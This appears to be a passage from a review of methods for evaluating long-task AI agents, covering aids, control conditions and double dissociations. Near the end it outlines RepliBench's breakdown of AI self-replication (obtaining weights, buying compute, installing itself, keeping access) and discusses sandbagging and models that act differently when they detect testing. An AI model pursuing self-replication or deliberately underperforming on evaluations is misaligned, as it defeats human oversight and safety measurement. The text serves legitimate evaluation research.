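If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing about 693. On a test of 100 single steps, the two models would usually score within a point or two of each other.

The models' accuracy also fell as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers. When the record was entirely correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at the hundredth step, so the length of the text did not cause the decline. When the record contained mistakes, the models made more mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected in this way. But their history can still affect them in other ways. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that recent models often adopted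 a weaker agent's drifted goal.

"Execution" here still combines more than one ability. The models did much better when they only looked up numbers or only added them, so they may have trouble keeping the total while doing both. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world jobs.

### Supplying one ability at a time

The opposite method leaves the task unchanged and gives the agent one aid. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three simple games: removing items from a list, searching a branching tree for a number, and crossing a grid with holes in it. Because the researchers had written the games, they could always work out a best next move.

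The test used three aids. One described the next step of an ideal plan, one gave the exact current state, and one deleted the earlier history. The third could be used only with the second, because an agent with neither the history nor a summary would not know where it was in the task. That left six combinations, including one with no aids.

Larger models do better, which leaves them less room to improve. The researchers therefore gave them longer tasks, so that models of every size succeeded about equally often without help. The planning aid then helped models of all sizes about equally, but deleting the history helped small models and harmed larger ones. Knowing the current state of the game helped most in the tree search, where a player has to return to untried branches, and hardly at all on the grid.

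The missing ability may therefore differ between tasks and models. The planning aid also supplied more than planning. It has to take the current position into account to identify the best next move, so an agent that follows it hardly needs to keep track of anything. This makes its benefit an upper limit on what better planning alone would achieve. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that an aid can also understate an ability's benefit, because it can fail when the model doesn't follow it.

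An agent with perfect memory may still make many errors. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) tested AI assistants under two conditions. In the first, they were given everything they needed to remember. In the second, they were also told which tools to use, in what order, and where to find the information each tool required. The extra guidance made little difference on questions about the remembered facts, which the assistants already answered almost perfectly, but it helped much more when they had to act on those facts.

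### An invented example

Suppose researchers give an agent 100 long tasks under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Aid | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Notes file | 35% |
| Supplied plan | 40% |
| Goal restated at intervals | 75% |

Restating the goal helps the agent, but the messages also interrupt it, which might break it out of a loop regardless of their content. The gain therefore doesn't establish that the agent lacks goal maintenance. A control condition should add messages of the same length at the same times, but with unrelated content. If the agent completes 70 percent of the tasks in that condition, the interruption explains most of the gain.

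Another control, equivalent to Manly's tones, could prompt the agent to think about what it is doing, without mentioning the goal. If this prompt helps as much as the full reminder, the agent had not lost the goal. If only the full reminder helps, the agent may have lost the goal or failed to find it among everything else in its context.

The small gain from notes doesn't show that the agent's memory is good. With 100 tasks per condition, a gap of at least five points would appear almost half the time even if notes made no difference. Detecting a true five-point gain 80 percent of the time would take roughly 1,400 tasks per condition. The agent may also have written poor notes or never opened them, so another condition should put accurate notes directly into its context.

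Even accurate notes may not affect what the agent does. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) calls it "behavioral state decay" when information such as a requirement or a failed attempt stops influencing an agent's next decision. It proposes a separate memory agent that decides when to remind the agent of such information. A notes file makes information available, while a reminder also presents it at a chosen moment, so the two aids may repair different failures.

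A written plan usually mentions the goal, so an agent that keeps rereading its plan is also being reminded of the goal. A fixed plan may also go out of date, so the agent given a plan should be free to change it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, describes a study in which agents made a complete plan and revised it only when necessary. On well-defined data tasks, they were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every step, and they used between a third and half as many tokens.

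The tasks must also be comparable. Notes will seem useless if a half-finished task shows what remains to be done, as H.M.'s display frames did. The researchers could pair each such task with one that the agent completes equally often without aids but that requires remembering something from much earlier. If notes help only with the second task, the agent has a memory problem that the first did not reveal.

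Finally, the researchers should try the aids together. If the three aids repaired independent causes of failure, their effects would multiply, and the agent with all three would complete

0.30 × (0.35 ÷ 0.30) × (0.40 ÷ 0.30) × (0.75 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 1.17

of its tasks. Nothing can complete 117 percent of its tasks, so the causes can't be independent. Suppose for simplicity that the aids never do harm and that chance plays no part. Notes then rescue 5 tasks in 100, the plan 10 and the restated goal 45. If these are all different tasks, the three aids together will complete at least 90. If the restated goal rescues every task that the other two do, the total could be as low as 75. A total above 90 would mean that some tasks needed more than one aid.

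### A double dissociation between two models

Now suppose that a second model also completes 30 percent of the tasks without help but responds differently to the aids:

| Model | Notes file | Goal restated |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 75% |
| Second | 70% | 40% |

Each model outperforms the other in one condition, which meets Shallice's requirement for a double dissociation. But the second model may have had more practice with notes files during training, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with other versions of each aid, such as a searchable memory and a to-do list. They should also choose the two models in advance, because fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and searching them all would probably turn up a striking pair by chance.

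Researchers can also look for a double dissociation within one agent by switching off its parts. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried this with an agent that played simple computer games. One part stored the current plan, and another linked each goal to the object it concerned. Removing the stored plan raised the agent's rate of abandoning the plan from 0 to 100 percent, but the agent still never aimed at the wrong object. Removing the links also caused no aiming errors, because other code prevented them, so Arjmandi found only half of a double dissociation.

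The evidence for even that half is weak. It comes from one game with three runs per condition, one of which gave no usable measure of abandonment, and the agent never completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs. The measure also nearly guarantees the result, because it counts how often the agent departs from the plan the full system would have made, and an agent that can't see that plan will rarely follow it.

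### Splitting a threat into steps

Tests for dangerous capabilities usually divide a threat into practical steps. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers self-replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers. The system would have to obtain its own weights, get computing power, install itself on the new computers and keep its access to them. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

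According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent. The best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. Stronger models have come out since.

These scores don't measure the chance that a model could complete the whole task. If each of the four steps had a 60 percent chance of success and the model got only one try, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. Retries would raise that chance, but it would be lower if the real steps were harder than the simplified tests or if the attempt were detected partway through. Separate tests also remove some of the demands that patients failed to meet on shopping trips. An agent that starts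 each step afresh doesn't have to remember the password it obtained in the first step or return to its goal after a long detour.

The institute found a similar gap in biology. Models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish, partly because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

RepliBench shows which step an agent fails at, but not which component it lacks. An agent might lose access to a computer because it forgot a renewal date, planned badly or became absorbed in another task. To find out which, researchers could run the weakest steps in a sealed simulation, with and without notes, plans and reminders. If a reminder raised the success rate from 20 to 70 percent, the weakness would offer little reassurance, because anyone could add the reminder. A safety case that relies on a missing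 gating component therefore needs an end-to-end test with the best available aids.

### When the score is wrong

A model can get a high score through practice. Keeping the questions private helps, as does using tasks like the block towers and the word sums, because a program can generate new examples for each test. This stops a model from memorising answers, but it can still practise on similar puzzles, so a test of planning should include kinds of task that resemble none of the public ones.

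Low scores can come from weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model to show what it can do. The details of a test can also change scores a great deal. When Haznitrama and colleagues changed pattern puzzles from multiple choice to free answers, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54 to 60.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56 to 38.5 percent. A model's scores can also vary between identical runs. In three runs of the easy spatial test with pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have been very weak evidence of its ability.

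The UK AI Security Institute says its results may understate what models can do, because it often can't train them further, doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't always build a special scaffold. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on a software benchmark by almost 40 percent compared with the best models using a minimal scaffold. In a safety test, understating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overstating them, because someone else may later find a better scaffold.

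A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote, so it could have missed sandbagging that their written reasoning didn't reveal. Detectors that use a model's internal activity worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger one doing a complex task with tools.

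Models may find it especially easy to recognise a test that isolates one capability, because real customers rarely need something like a two-block tower. Researchers could hide the same measuring task inside an ordinary-looking job and compare the scores. But a lower score on the hidden version wouldn't by itself show that a model had recognised the isolated test, because the models that Everitt and colleagues tested also measured less carefully when measuring was part of a larger task.
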